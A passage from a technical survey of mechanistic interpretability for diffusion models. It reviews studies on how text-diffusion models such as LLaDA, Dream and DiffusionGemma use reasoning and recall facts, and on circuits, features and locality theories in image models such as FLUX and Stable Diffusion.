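The improvement came from the evidence, not just from a second attempt. When the inserted message said the evidence was missing, the models answered correctly only 33.6% of the time after both the answer and the reasoning were erased. When the evidence was false, they chose the matching false answer 90.0% of the time after the same erasure. Leaving the old reasoning on the canvas tended to bias the new answer towards the old one.

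This effect varies with the model and the type of question. On 100 questions with short written answers, erasing the reasoning as well as the answer raised accuracy by 46 points for LLaDA and 63 for iLLaDA, but by only 1 for Dream.

Liao and Li tested whether the content of the reasoning matters by transplanting it between runs on the same question, one with true evidence and one with false. They left the evidence in the receiving run unchanged. With reasoning from the opposite run, accuracy fell from 70.4% to 54.0% when the evidence was true and rose from 29.1% to 48.2% when it was false. On average, the transplant moved results 17.8 percentage points towards the answer the transplanted reasoning supported.

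Liao and Li also transplanted the same tokens in shuffled order. The intact reasoning moved results 28.3 points further than the shuffled version. Since this exceeds 17.8, the models must have followed the evidence more closely with shuffled reasoning than with their own, by about 10 points. Shuffled text seems to have little effect on the answer, so the evidence determines it. Shuffling also makes text less fluent, as they acknowledge, so the comparison shows that word order matters but not whether the effect comes from meaning or fluency.

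They then looked for the reasoning tokens that kept an answer from changing, using 50 questions and two of the models. For one ranking, they hid the answer and measured how much the probability of each reasoning token changed. For the other, they hid one reasoning token at a time and measured how much the probability of the answer changed. The two rankings correlated weakly (0.115), and their top quarters shared 30% of their tokens, compared with 25% expected by chance. A token that depends heavily on the answer may therefore have little influence over it.

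Ranking tokens by their effect on the answer was more useful, but it didn't reveal a small set of words that determined the answer. With true evidence, accuracy was 46% after erasing the answer alone, 70% after also erasing the highest-ranked 75% of tokens, and 99% after erasing all the reasoning. Several words may carry the same information, so hiding them one at a time would underestimate their combined effect.

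In these models, old reasoning stays on the canvas unless someone erases it. DiffusionGemma could revise its reasoning in response to new evidence, so its answers might be easier to change. Repeating the experiment on DiffusionGemma would require clearing the vectors as well as the reasoning tokens, because the vectors could preserve the old reasoning after its tokens were erased.

### Tracing influence inside the network

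Looking for influence with gradients takes less compute. Gradients estimate how much a small change in each input would affect the output. *Temporally-Resolved Token Attribution Reveals the Generation Dynamics of Diffusion Language Models* (Aswal and Hudelot, 2026) divides the prompt's effect on an output among the prompt's words, separately for each layer and denoising step. The paper tests this on puzzles that require following a chain of facts, using a small masked model with 355 million parameters. The method gave the correct chain about as much weight in the 69 wrong answers as in the 286 right ones. The model can therefore be sensitive to the right facts and still give the wrong answer. Aswal and Hudelot treat their results as hypotheses that need confirming by intervention.

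Copying activations is one such intervention. Yao, Song and colleagues (2026), in *TimeROME-DLM*, used it on LLaDA to trace how facts about a person reach the answer. They first recorded a normal run. In another run they added noise to the embeddings of the person's name, so that the model could no longer recall the fact. They then repeated the noisy run but copied in activations from the normal run at one layer and one denoising step. The effect is

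ln p(correct answer, with copying) − ln p(correct answer, without copying)

measured at later steps. If copying raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.10, for example, the effect is ln 5, or about 1.6 nats.

Averaged over eight facts, the effect was strongest in layers 8 to 19 of 32, and at steps 1 and 2 of a run numbered 0 to 7. Information at those steps can restore the answer, but other steps matter too. When Yao and colleagues used the same approach to suppress facts, changing the activations at every step lowered the log-probability of the original answers by 83 nats, compared with 32 nats for changing them at step 2 alone.

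The location is less certain than the map suggests. Yao and colleagues found only small effects from copying the output of a layer's attention part or feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found a clear early effect in the feed-forward parts of LLaDA and Dream, at the same place as in two left-to-right models. It copied several neighbouring layers at once because copying a single layer had little effect, which may explain part of the disagreement. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also reports an early feed-forward effect in both masked models.

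These experiments follow a fact from the prompt to the answer, but the square-number case requires tracing how one part of the output influences another. A researcher could run DiffusionGemma twice, once with correct working and once with false working, and copy the activations for the working from one run to the other at a single step. If the answer followed the copied working, the experiment would show that the working can influence the answer at that step. Engels and colleagues list this kind of copying across denoising steps among the open problems for DiffusionGemma.

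## Features and circuits inside text diffusion models

Copying activations between runs can show which layers and steps affect an answer, but not what the network computes there. To find that out, researchers have begun to examine single denoising steps with tools built for left-to-right models. These tools may work once researchers refit them to a diffusion model, or a probe fitted to a left-to-right model may work on its diffusion counterpart without refitting. Success without refitting is much stronger evidence that the two models represent information similarly.

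### Features in masked models

In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on two masked models, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B, and on two left-to-right models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-7B and LLaMA-3-8B. They picked six layers in each model (1, 5, 10, 14, 23 and 27 in Dream) and learned about 16,000 features per layer from 150 million tokens. For the masked models, they trained separate autoencoders on blanks and visible words, because the activations at a blank represent a guess, while those at a visible word represent something known.

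Reconstruction improved as the autoencoders used more features, and deep layers needed more of them than early and middle layers. However, the measure inflates the scores because it compares the error with the total squared size of the activations without first subtracting their average. If that average made up 90% of the total, an autoencoder that output only the average for every text would score 0.9.

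A more demanding check replaces the real activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and runs the rest of the network. In left-to-right models this usually makes predictions worse. In the early layers of Dream and LLaDA it sometimes made them better, mostly when the autoencoder used few features. Perhaps the reconstruction removes unhelpful information that the mask tokens add, but nobody has tested this. A faithful reconstruction would leave the loss unchanged, so even an improvement means the autoencoder altered the computation.

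To label the features, a language model described each one from the passages that activated it most, then used its description to pick out the activating passages in a mixed set. Four published examples show how much the labels vary:

| Feature description | Passages judged correctly, of 14 |
|---|---|
| The letters "ht" | 14 |
| The Internet of Things | 13 |
| Single-letter variables in formulas | 10 |
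| The letter "e" | 4 |

Four of the 14 passages activated the formula feature, so a judge that picked none would also have scored 10.

### Steering at every step

Wang and colleagues then added feature directions to the activations while the models wrote 30 tokens. They added each direction once per pass in Qwen, which wrote from left to right, and at every position in each of 30 denoising steps in Dream. The table shows how much more strongly the text expressed the feature's concept and how much its perplexity rose. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is according to a language model, so a rise suggests less fluent writing. The Dream figures use the autoencoders trained on blanks.

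| Layer | Concept gain, Qwen | Concept gain, Dream | Perplexity rise, Qwen | Perplexity rise, Dream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 39% | 11% |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 35% | 12% |
| 14 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 26% | 37% |
| 23 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 43% | 35% |
| 27 | 0.03 | 0.29 | 19% | −1% |

Up to layer 14, steering moved Dream and Qwen towards the concept about equally. Dream did better at layers 1 and 10 because its text stayed more fluent. The big difference was at layer 27, where steering barely worked on Qwen. Wang and colleagues describe Dream's advantage in deep layers as typically two- to tenfold, but that ratio means little at layer 27, where Qwen's combined score is slightly below zero.

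Dream was also steered far more times, which might explain a stronger effect, though the sample texts suggest the explanation isn't that simple. With 10 denoising steps, a feature for bounds and limits made Dream write repeatedly about lower and upper limits, but with 50 steps, the text mentioned an upper limit once and moved on. The later steps apparently let the model smooth over the effects of steering.

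### Features that change after the word is fixed

Unlike a left-to-right model, where the activations at a finished token never change, a masked model recomputes them at every step. To measure how much the activations change, Wang and colleagues ran Dream on 800 grade-school mathematics problems, filling in one token at each of 128 steps, and compared each position's most active features from one step to the next.

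The model solved 8% of the problems when it filled positions in random order, 56% when it started with the positions where the top candidate was furthest ahead of the runner-up, and 59% when it started with the lowest-entropy positions. Under the two confidence-based orders, features at blank positions shifted early and then settled, while deep-layer features kept changing after the model had filled the position. Under the random order, features changed less throughout.

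Wang and colleagues suggest that these patterns could help in designing better orders. With only three orders, it is hard to tell whether features that change more help the model or just occur alongside coherent text. Anyone interpreting the model still has to account for the continued change, because the same word's features may differ between step 40 and step 100. The strongest feature at each position was mostly stable, so the drift is largely among the weaker ones.

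An autoencoder trained on the base version of Dream also worked on the instruction-tuned version, except at layer 27, the deepest layer. Fine-tuning can therefore stop an existing autoencoder from working there.

### Circuits before and after conversion

Developers made the diffusion models Dream and DiffuLLaMA by retraining the autoregressive models Qwen2.5-7B and LLaMA-2-7B, respectively. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) uses these pairs to study whether a converted model keeps its old circuits. A circuit here is a set of connections between attention heads and feed-forward blocks that together produce a behaviour.

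The models were tested on four tasks. Two require only the text to the left of the answer: naming who received a toy ("John and Mary went to the store. John gave a toy to…") and continuing with a later year than the one mentioned. The other two depend on the whole sequence: combining numbers to reach a target, such as 6 × (8 − 4) = 24, and filling in a missing phrase.

For each task, Kong and colleagues made pairs of prompts that differ in the detail determining the answer. They used gradients to estimate how much each connection contributes to the difference in output, and kept the top 1,000. A weighted average of layer numbers shows where the important connections are. The counts of shared connections below are calculated from their published overlaps.

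| Task | Pair | Connections shared, of 1,000 | Average layer before | Average layer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | Qwen, Dream | 324 | 17.5 | 20.4 |
| Names | LLaMA, DiffuLLaMA | 162 | 18.2 | 19.8 |
| Years | Qwen, Dream | 450 | 18.7 | 14.4 |
| Years | LLaMA, DiffuLLaMA | 102 | 17.3 | 11.7 |
| Reaching a target | Qwen, Dream | 16 | 16.5 | 4.8 |
| Reaching a target | LLaMA, DiffuLLaMA | 62 | 17.1 | 5.3 |
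| Missing phrase | Qwen, Dream | 367 | 13.7 | 3.8 |
| Missing phrase | LLaMA, DiffuLLaMA | 35 | 13.1 | 3.9 |

Kong and colleagues conclude that conversion preserves circuits that still suit the task and reorganises the rest. The depth of the important connections supports this better than the number of shared connections, since Qwen and Dream share more connections on the missing-phrase task than on the names task. The clearest case is the target-reaching task, where the important connections moved about 12 layers earlier in both pairs of models.

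The missing-phrase result is less certain. The main figure for Dream, an average layer of 3.8, comes from runs with three denoising steps, but a separate check found an average of about 10.6 with either two or four steps. These figures are hard to reconcile, and the real shift could be closer to three layers than to ten.

Interventions give some support to the circuits on two tasks. On the names task, disabling the shared connections cut accuracy to 28.1%, while disabling the same number of randomly chosen unshared connections left it at 92.4%. On the arithmetic task of reaching a target, zeroing the selected parts of layers 2 to 8 cut the masked model's accuracy from 91.2% to 35.2%, while zeroing random or later parts left it at 89.4%. This second test is weaker evidence because everything after the early layers depends on them. Zeroing the same parts on an unrelated task would show whether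 the effect is specific to arithmetic. The 91.2% also can't come from a typical sample, since Dream solves 47.7% of these problems overall and DiffuLLaMA 32.2%.

Converting an autoregressive model into a diffusion model may make its individual components harder to interpret. In Qwen, the logit lens linked one important head on the names task to "Dan" and another to "Ben". In Dream, it linked two important feed-forward blocks to "Browser" and "Kremlin". Qwen's components were generally much more sharply tuned than Dream's, but LLaMA's were already broadly tuned on some tasks before conversion, so this difference depends partly on the starting model.

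Some early-layer processing doesn't seem to come from conversion. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* traced how Dream recalls facts by damaging the prompt and then restoring activations. Attention at the subject's name mattered most in layers 0 to 5 and hardly at all after that. Attention at the words for the relation, such as a birthplace, mattered in layers 18 to 23, and the blank mattered most near the output. LLaDA, a diffusion model from the start of its training, shows the same sequence.

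Masked diffusion models also organise attention differently from left-to-right models, which tend to direct a lot of it to the start of the text. According to *Revealing the Attention Floating Mechanism in Masked Diffusion Models* (2026), early layers in masked models attend to structural tokens whose location shifts during denoising, and deeper layers attend more to content.

### Copying from the past and the future

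The most complete account of a mechanism so far is for induction, in which a model fills in a repeated context by copying what appeared there before. If a text mentions "Marie Curie won" and later "Marie", a left-to-right model can predict "Curie" in two stages. An early attention head stores at "Curie" the information that the preceding word was "Marie". At the second "Marie", a later head uses that information to attend to "Curie" and copy it.

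A masked model can't search this way, because the position it has to fill holds a blank and every blank has the same embedding. Catruna and Radoi (2026), in *Induction in Both Directions*, worked out what happens instead. Suppose the second passage reads "Marie ___ won":

1. First-layer heads record each position's neighbours. The blank receives "Marie" from the left and "won" from the right, and so does "Curie" in the first passage.
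2. Second-layer heads at the blank look for a position with a matching record. Some match the left neighbour and others the right.
3. Those heads raise the score of the word they find, "Curie".

Masked models can fill a blank in a repeated passage by copying from the complete version, whether it comes before or after the blank. Catruna and Radoi trained small models with one to three layers of attention and no feed-forward blocks, in matched left-to-right and masked versions. They tested the models on 256 random tokens repeated once, so that only copying could help, and measured how much the repetition raised the log-probability of the right token. One-layer models gained almost nothing. Two-layer masked models gained 4.13 nats when copying from earlier text and 4.07 when copying from later text, which makes the right token about 60 times as probable.

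Access to neighbours on both sides explains the masked models' advantage. With only the left neighbours visible, the two-layer masked models gained 2.23 nats, less than the 3.46 nats their left-to-right counterparts gained. With both sides visible, the masked models gained 4.39 nats.

To test the mechanism, Catruna and Radoi replaced one head's output at a time with its average. In simplified copies of the two-layer models, which gained 3.5 to 3.9 nats, removing the main left-neighbour head reduced this gain by 2.1 to 2.5 nats, and removing the main right-neighbour head reduced it by 1.6 to 2.1. They also gave the models two conflicting passages, one that matched the blank's left neighbour and supported answer A, and one that matched its right neighbour and supported answer B. The models rated A and B nearly equal. Removing either head shifted the models towards the answer supported by the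 other neighbour.

The same models also encode how much of the text is masked, without receiving this number as an input. A probe at a single position could not detect the masked share at the input, but after the first attention layer it explained 82% to 91% of the variation. Adding masks far away made predictions less certain even when the nearby words stayed the same. Copying the direction that encodes the masked share from a heavily masked run into a lightly masked one reproduced 13% to 88% of that effect, averaging about 40%. The models thus have an internal estimate of how far denoising has progressed, which partly determines their confidence.

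These are toy models, and random tokens are very different from ordinary language. Catruna and Radoi also warn that models with random-token noise may learn something different. DiffusionGemma has no blank symbol to count or to trigger a search, and a position's neighbours may also be noise. Its self-conditioning vectors could supply a guess to search with, but researchers have not yet looked for an induction circuit in DiffusionGemma.

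### Gemma 4's tools on DiffusionGemma

In the August 2026 replication of the truncation experiments, the researchers also took interpretability tools fitted to Gemma 4 and applied them directly to DiffusionGemma. They first compared the two models' activations on the same texts. The activations became less similar from layer to layer, partly because of DiffusionGemma's extra training and partly because of its two-way attention.

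Despite this, probes and steering directions from Gemma 4 largely worked in DiffusionGemma. The researchers trained probes for 56 yes-or-no concepts, such as whether a headline is clickbait, on up to 1,024 examples of Gemma 4's activations, and most still separated the examples in DiffusionGemma. They also computed steering directions for 11 concepts by subtracting the average activations for one kind of text from those for its opposite. When they added a direction in one DiffusionGemma run and subtracted it in another, a judge who didn't know which was which could usually tell the runs apart.

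Probes can work on both models even when the models' representations have low overall similarity. Suppose Gemma 4 represents a text as (3, 4) and DiffusionGemma represents it as (3, −4). The cosine similarity is −0.28, but a probe that reads only the first number gets 3 from both. The result shows that DiffusionGemma kept many of the directions people had looked for, but not what happened to the rest.

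The Jacobian lens adapts the logit lens to layers that represent words differently from the final one. It first translates a vector *h* with a matrix *J* and then converts it into word scores:

scores = unembed(J · h)

*J* is the average effect that a small change at that layer has on the final layer, estimated from general text. The researchers measured how often a known intermediate result ranked among the top 20 words. Lenses fitted to either model worked on both. In one poem, the lens showed the rhyme a line before the model reached it. On some problems, DiffusionGemma also represented a number at a position to the left of the number, which causal attention would prevent, so a concept may not belong to the word where the lens finds it.

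DiffusionGemma is probably an easy case. Its conversion from Gemma 4 was short compared with the original training, so there was little pressure to rebuild every representation. The researchers expect their result to apply to other converted models, which are cheap to make and so more likely to reach users, but perhaps not to other designs. The probes also read complete texts at the last position, which provides little evidence about a canvas that is still half noise. If Kong and colleagues are right, conversion affects planning much more than recalling a name, so probes for single concepts may miss the largest changes.

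Autoencoders can find features in LLaDA even though it has no parent model, but researchers had to train the autoencoders from scratch. Engels and colleagues think researchers will need tools that translate activations into ordinary sentences if future models that reason in vectors do worse on the group's transparency tests.

### A diffusion model built to be interpretable

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, argue against fitting interpretability tools to a model after training. They point out that a probe can find information the network never uses, and they cite work in which random autoencoders did as well as trained ones on some tests. *DLM-Scope* does not include a random-autoencoder control. The team works at Guide Labs, which built the model they describe, Steerling-8B. They therefore have a commercial interest in showing that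 interpretability has few drawbacks, and they also chose the measures of success.

Steerling is a masked diffusion model that generates text block by block, much as DiffusionGemma does canvas by canvas. Madsen and colleagues give three reasons for choosing diffusion. First, the model trains on text with masked words, so masking a word is a fair way to measure its effect. Second, the model predicts several tokens together, which suits concepts that span a phrase. Third, it can fill a block in any order, so when someone steers it towards a concept, it can place that concept anywhere in the block.

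Just before the output, a concept module splits the network's final vector *h* into three parts:

h = known concepts + unknown concepts + remainder

The known concepts come from a library of more than 33,000 topics and styles, which an automatic system used to label the training text. The unknown concepts are directions that the model learns without labels. Word scores are a linear function of *h*, so each score also splits exactly into the same parts. For example, a score of 5.0 might consist of 3.0 from the known concepts, 1.5 from the unknown ones and 0.5 from the remainder.

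The exactness alone guarantees little, because any vector equals some chosen parts plus a remainder. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge this and use extra training losses to make the prediction depend on the concepts. They report that concepts, including the unknown ones, account for 87.6% of the size of the word scores. This figure could be high even if the prediction depended mostly on unlabelled directions. In the example, the known and unknown concepts together account for 90%, and they would still do so if the known ones contributed 0.5 and the unknown ones 4.0.

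The labels are moderately good. A language model rated how well each known concept's most strongly linked words matched its description, and the average was 3.77 out of 5. Predictions of which concepts a passage contains have an average error of 0.002, but the error would be low anyway because only a few of the many concepts are present at once. If a typical passage had 10 of 33,000 labels, assigning every concept a probability of 10 in 33,000 would give an error of about 0.003.

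There is stronger evidence that a model can be made interpretable without losing much performance. Steerling's average benchmark performance was within about 10% of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. Across smaller models, all four of the team's interpretability measures improved with more training.

That improvement also appeared in left-to-right models with the same concept module, so the module doesn't need diffusion. The argument for masking specifically depends on tracing outputs to input words, which none of the four measures tests. Steerling's tracing method also departs from that argument. It moves gradually from the blank's embedding to the word's embedding and adds up the gradients along the way, but training covers only the two endpoints, not the mixtures between them.

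Steering works by adding a concept's direction to the network. Subtracting that direction to remove the concept lowers the scores of related words, but it also raises the scores of words that point the opposite way. Subtracting a publishing concept, for example, promoted "problem" and "breakpoints", so the team now lowers only the scores of related words.

Madsen and colleagues say that their guarantee covers specified questions about the output, not every neuron or attention head. The module sits after all the transformer layers, so it can show that a concept raised a word's score but not how the network arrived at that concept.

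### From one step to a whole run

All these mechanisms operate within one pass of the network, and the sampler determines what the next pass receives. In Catruna and Radoi's conflict test, the circuit explains why answers A and B are almost equally likely. If the sampler picks A, later steps can copy it elsewhere, and the finished text may look as if A had been the more likely answer from the start. An explanation of that text would have to include the circuit, the random draw and the later copying.

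Kong and colleagues come closest to following a circuit through a run. Across denoising steps, more than 70% of the important heads and blocks stayed the same, while the connections between them varied more. However, the names task uses only one step, and their main results average over the steps, so those results can't show whether a connection at step 3 produced the number that another connection used at step 7.

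In principle, researchers could treat a 12-step run as one network made of 12 copies of the model and trace connections from each copy to the next. Gradients can't pass through the random choice of a token, so the usual method couldn't score connections that run through the canvas. In DiffusionGemma, gradients could still pass through the self-conditioning vectors, but the resulting map would leave out everything that travelled through the tokens. To cover both routes, researchers would have to change tokens directly and rerun the later steps many times, because the sampler is random.

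## Tracing an image back to its prompt and starting noise

Image models can use a deterministic sampler, which avoids a difficulty that DiffusionGemma's random sampler creates. The only randomness is then in the starting noise, so the same model, settings, prompt and starting noise produce the same image every time, apart from tiny rounding differences. Researchers can replay a run, change one thing and attribute any difference in the image to that change.

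If rerunning "a white stop sign" produces a red sign again, the replay shows that the result was fixed from the start, but not why "white" had no effect. Researchers have looked for such reasons in the model's attention, in circuits of features inside the network, and in a formula that predicts the image without running the network.

### Attention maps

In Stable Diffusion, the prompt reaches the image through cross-attention. Each cross-attention layer compares the vector at each image location with a vector for each prompt token, and softmax turns the match scores into weights. The layer then adds a weighted sum of "value" vectors, one per token, to the vector at that location. *What the DAAM* (Tang et al., 2022) turned these weights into heat maps. For "a cat on a sofa", the map for "cat" shows where attention to that word was strongest, which is usually where the cat is.

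A large attention weight doesn't prove that a word had much influence, because the word's contribution also depends on its value vector. Suppose a location gives "cat" a weight of 0.7 and "sofa" 0.3, but their value vectors have lengths of 0.1 and 2. Then "cat" adds a vector of length 0.07 and "sofa" adds one of length 0.6. Later layers may also cancel what either word added.

The vector for one word can carry information about others, too. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) found features in the image model FLUX.1 for the location "left" that were active across the phrase "red house on the left". A map for "house" could therefore partly reflect the word "left".

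### Changing the prompt partway

A more direct test keeps the starting noise fixed and switches the prompt during the run, for example from "a cat" to "a dog" after 10 of 50 steps. If the final image shows a dog, the prompt could still determine the animal at that point. Mazur and colleagues credit Balaji and colleagues (2022) with establishing that image models rely on the text early in a run and make little use of it later.

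If the image still shows a cat after researchers switch the prompt from "cat" to "dog" partway through generation, the network may have stopped using the text, or it may still use the text but be unable to turn a half-formed cat into a dog. Switching the prompt also doesn't show which part of the network made the word affect the image. To find that out, researchers have to alter a component and rerun generation from the same noise.

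Mazur and colleagues did this with the features for "cat" on the text side of FLUX.1[schnell], a version of FLUX.1 that needs only four steps. They used 12 prompts with three starting noises each. Suppressing the features in the first two steps removed the cat from 72% of the images, while suppressing them equally strongly in the last two steps never removed it.

### Building a circuit

The first 19 blocks of FLUX.1 keep separate vectors for text and images, which exchange information only through attention. Each block also has two feed-forward parts, one for text and one for images. Mazur and colleagues modelled these parts in the first 16 blocks with 32 transcoders. Like a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder uses a short list of active features, but it predicts a feed-forward part's output from its input. This lets researchers calculate how one feature affects another through the layers between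 them.

Each transcoder also adjusts its input according to the denoising step. The researchers tested removing this adjustment in two layers. Without it, the text transcoders had about twice the error or needed up to five times as many active features, while the image transcoders hardly changed.

The researchers then built a graph in four stages:

1. They ran the model on a prompt and recorded its activations at one denoising step.
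2. They held the attention weights, the normalisation factors and the set of active features at their recorded values, and added back whatever the transcoders had missed. The output stayed the same, but each feature's input became a plain sum of contributions.
3. They chose a target feature, such as one that responds to red areas, and calculated what each earlier feature contributed to it. A contribution is the source feature's activation multiplied by the strength of its connection to the target.
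4. They repeated this for the most influential sources, up to 1,000 times, then merged copies of the same feature at different positions and dropped the weakest links.

For the prompt "a white stop sign", features on the words "stop sign" raise the red feature's activation and features for "white" lower it. If they contributed +9 and −4, for example, the red feature would stay active and the sign would come out red.

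These graphs are incomplete, especially on the image side. On average, known sources account for 46% of the quantity being explained for image features and 84% for text features. For image features, another 30% comes from transcoder errors and sources the researchers didn't expand. Since the graphs describe a simplified network, the researchers also removed individual features from the original network and measured the effect on other features. The median rank correlation between these effects and the graphs' predictions was 0.69 for image targets and 0.56 for text targets.

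### From the prompt to the unfinished image

Mazur and colleagues built graphs for 20 image features at four noise levels to see how the circuits change during a run. The table shows what share of the total contribution came from the image side. The rest came from the text.

| Noise level | FLUX.1[schnell] | FLUX.1[dev] | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (pure noise) | 10% | 22% | 9% |
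| About 0.75 | 71% | 80% | 31% |
| About 0.5 | 89% | 89% | 44% |
| About 0.25 | 95% | 94% | 64% |

The low starting figures are unsurprising, because there is no picture to use yet. The later figures suggest that the FLUX models stop using the text, which would explain why late changes to the "cat" features had no effect. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium still gets about a third of the total from the text at the lowest noise level, so the timing of the shift depends on the model.

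Each graph takes the unfinished image at its step as given, so graphs from late in a run mostly trace features to content that earlier steps produced. Tracing that content back to the prompt would require connecting the graphs from all four steps, which Mazur and colleagues did not do.

### Interventions based on the graphs

The researchers tested their circuits in ten experiments with 4,099 labelled items. Annotators compared an original image with an altered one and answered a fixed question without knowing what had changed. Five of the experiments had three annotators each, and the other five had one.

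In one experiment, the graph for a cat feature showed a text feature that responds to "dog" and inhibits cat features. On prompts asking for a dog, strongly suppressing the dog features removed the dog in 29 of 36 images but produced a cat in only one. Suppressing the cat-inhibiting feature alone never produced a cat. Suppressing both turned the dog into a cat in 36% of images, even with weaker settings. Because the settings differed between conditions, the increase can't be attributed entirely to suppressing the additional feature.

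In another experiment, suppressing five features that respond to the words "baseball bat" replaced or removed the bat in 46% of images. The graph also included five features for related words, such as "batter" and "glove". The annotators judged that suppressing these left a bat-shaped object that no longer looked like a baseball bat in 87.5% of images. The figure was 37.5% when a vision-language model was given the same instructions, because it still recognised many of the objects as bats.

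The strictest comparison used objects that the model tends to draw in red whatever colour the prompt specifies. The researchers suppressed the red feature along with three other features, chosen in different ways. Each row below covers 240 images labelled by one annotator.

| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 1% |
| Red feature only | 56% | 0% |
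| Plus the three most active on the prompt | 64% | 0.4% |
| Plus the three with the largest contrast to a neutral prompt | 23% | 76% |
| Plus the three most often active alongside it | 77% | 22% |
| Plus three from the graph | 82% | 14% |

Suppressing the features in the graph worked clearly better than suppressing the red feature alone. Its lead on colour over suppressing the features that are often active alongside the red one was not statistically significant. It did destroy fewer objects, but that advantage shrank from 8 points to 2.5 when the vision-language model did the labelling. The graph's lead on colour was larger in the two other image models, which only the vision-language model judged, at 19 and 24 points.

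"Suppressing" here means multiplying a feature's activation by a negative number, often between −15 and −80. As with the concept removals in Stable Diffusion, success doesn't show that the model relied on the feature at its original strength. As a control in an experiment on reflections in water, suppressing two features ranked low in the graph left all 85 images unchanged, which makes it less likely that any large disturbance would have the same effect.

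### Where the circuits fail

Some features recognizably represent part of the prompt but have little effect on the image. For prompts such as "a room without a cat", the text side of the model contains a feature for emptiness that responds to "without". Amplifying it and related features raised the share of images with no cat from 9% to only 12.5%, whereas suppressing the features for "cat" removed the cat from all 80 images.

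Counting failed in a different way. Amplifying a larger number word produced more objects, but the average never matched the number named. When the prompt asked for five objects, the model drew 5.3 on average. Amplifying "three" gave 4.3, "four" 5.5, "five" 6.4 and "seven" 8.1.

The case studies also came from an exploratory search of about 2,000 features and 150 graphs, so their success rates don't show how often a randomly chosen graph would lead to a useful intervention.

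### A formula for the output

In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2024) started from the training objective instead of a trained network. The ideal prediction is an average over the possible clean images, which for a finite training set are just the training images. As the noise falls, one of them becomes almost certain, so a perfect denoiser can only reproduce its training data. Real models produce new images, so something must prevent them from learning this solution.

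Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, have two restrictions that could do this. One is locality, meaning that the prediction for a pixel depends only on a patch around it. The other is translation symmetry, meaning that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount. Kamb and Ganguli derived the best prediction possible under both:

predicted pixel = Σ wⱼ cⱼ

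wⱼ ∝ exp(−‖patch − √a · training patchⱼ‖² / (2(1 − a)))

The sum covers every patch in every training image, cⱼ is the centre pixel of training patch *j*, and *a* is the signal share. The weights add up to 1 and are larger for training patches that resemble the noisy patch.

In their simplest example, the training set has one black image and one white one. If black is −1, white is +1 and the signal share is 0.25, a 3 × 3 patch with an average pixel value of 0.2 gives the white patch a weight of 0.92, and the predicted centre pixel is 0.83. Where the average is −0.2, the prediction is −0.83, so one area can turn white while another turns black. If the formula instead used all 1,024 pixels of a 32 × 32 image, an average of 0.2 would make white almost certain everywhere, and the result would be the white training image.

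By the end of a run, each pixel equals the centre of the training patch closest to its surroundings. The image is a patchwork of pieces from different training images, and translation symmetry lets those pieces come from any location in them. Neighbouring pixels have overlapping patches, so the pieces fit together locally, but distant parts of the image may be inconsistent with each other.

This explains familiar errors such as trousers with three legs, which the formula and trained networks both produced from the same starting noise. The patches start large and shrink to 3 × 3 pixels. Late in a run they are less than about 5 pixels wide, so one side of a garment can develop a leg without any information about how many legs there already are.

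### How well the formula fits

Kamb and Ganguli compared the formula's images with those of two types of convolutional network, a small ResNet and a larger U-Net, for 100 starting noises per dataset. The table gives the median r² across pixels, where 1 is a perfect match. "Memorising" refers to the unrestricted formula, which can only reproduce training images.

| Dataset | ResNet, formula | ResNet, memorising | U-Net, formula | U-Net, memorising |
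|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR10 (small photographs) | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.55 |

The memorising column matters because some datasets contain very similar pictures. On clothing, copying training images already scores 0.80, which makes a score of 0.93 less impressive. On photographs, the gap between the two scores is large.

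For faces, the U-Net figure comes from a version of the formula without translation symmetry, which fitted better than the full version (0.90 versus 0.85). The U-Net can use the whole image, so its output can depend on a pixel's position, and eyes and mouths appear in similar places across this dataset.

The formula depends partly on the networks, because Kamb and Ganguli chose the patch size at each step by matching a trained network's predictions. The networks also took 150 steps, while the formula took 20. When both took 20, the best fits ranged from 0.81 to 0.94, and the researchers have no explanation for the difference.

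Attention breaks the locality assumption because it lets distant parts of an image affect each other directly. For a U-Net with attention trained on CIFAR10, the median r² fell to 0.77, still above the 0.48 from copying training images. In the largest group of results, the network seemed to form a coherent object from the formula's patchwork, often by separating it from a smoother background. The formula doesn't explain how attention does this.

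### Extending the theory beyond convolutions

Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization*, found a similar local tendency across several architectures, including ones that aren't purely convolutional. Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, argue that this tendency comes from the training images. In natural photographs, nearby pixels are usually the most useful for removing noise, so a network can learn locality without having it built in. The survey *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that changing the training images' pixel statistics too subtly for people to see changed which pixels a network used. Adding locality learned from the data to Kamb and Ganguli's formula gave the most accurate model of this kind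 so far.

Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli (2026), in *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models*, tested the local formula on U-Nets with attention and on diffusion transformers, training each on 10,000 images. They chose patch sizes by how well the formula denoised held-out images, without fitting them to the network.

| Dataset | Transformer, 30 epochs | Transformer, 400 epochs | U-Net, 30 epochs | U-Net, 400 epochs |
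|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR10 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| MNIST | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.92 |

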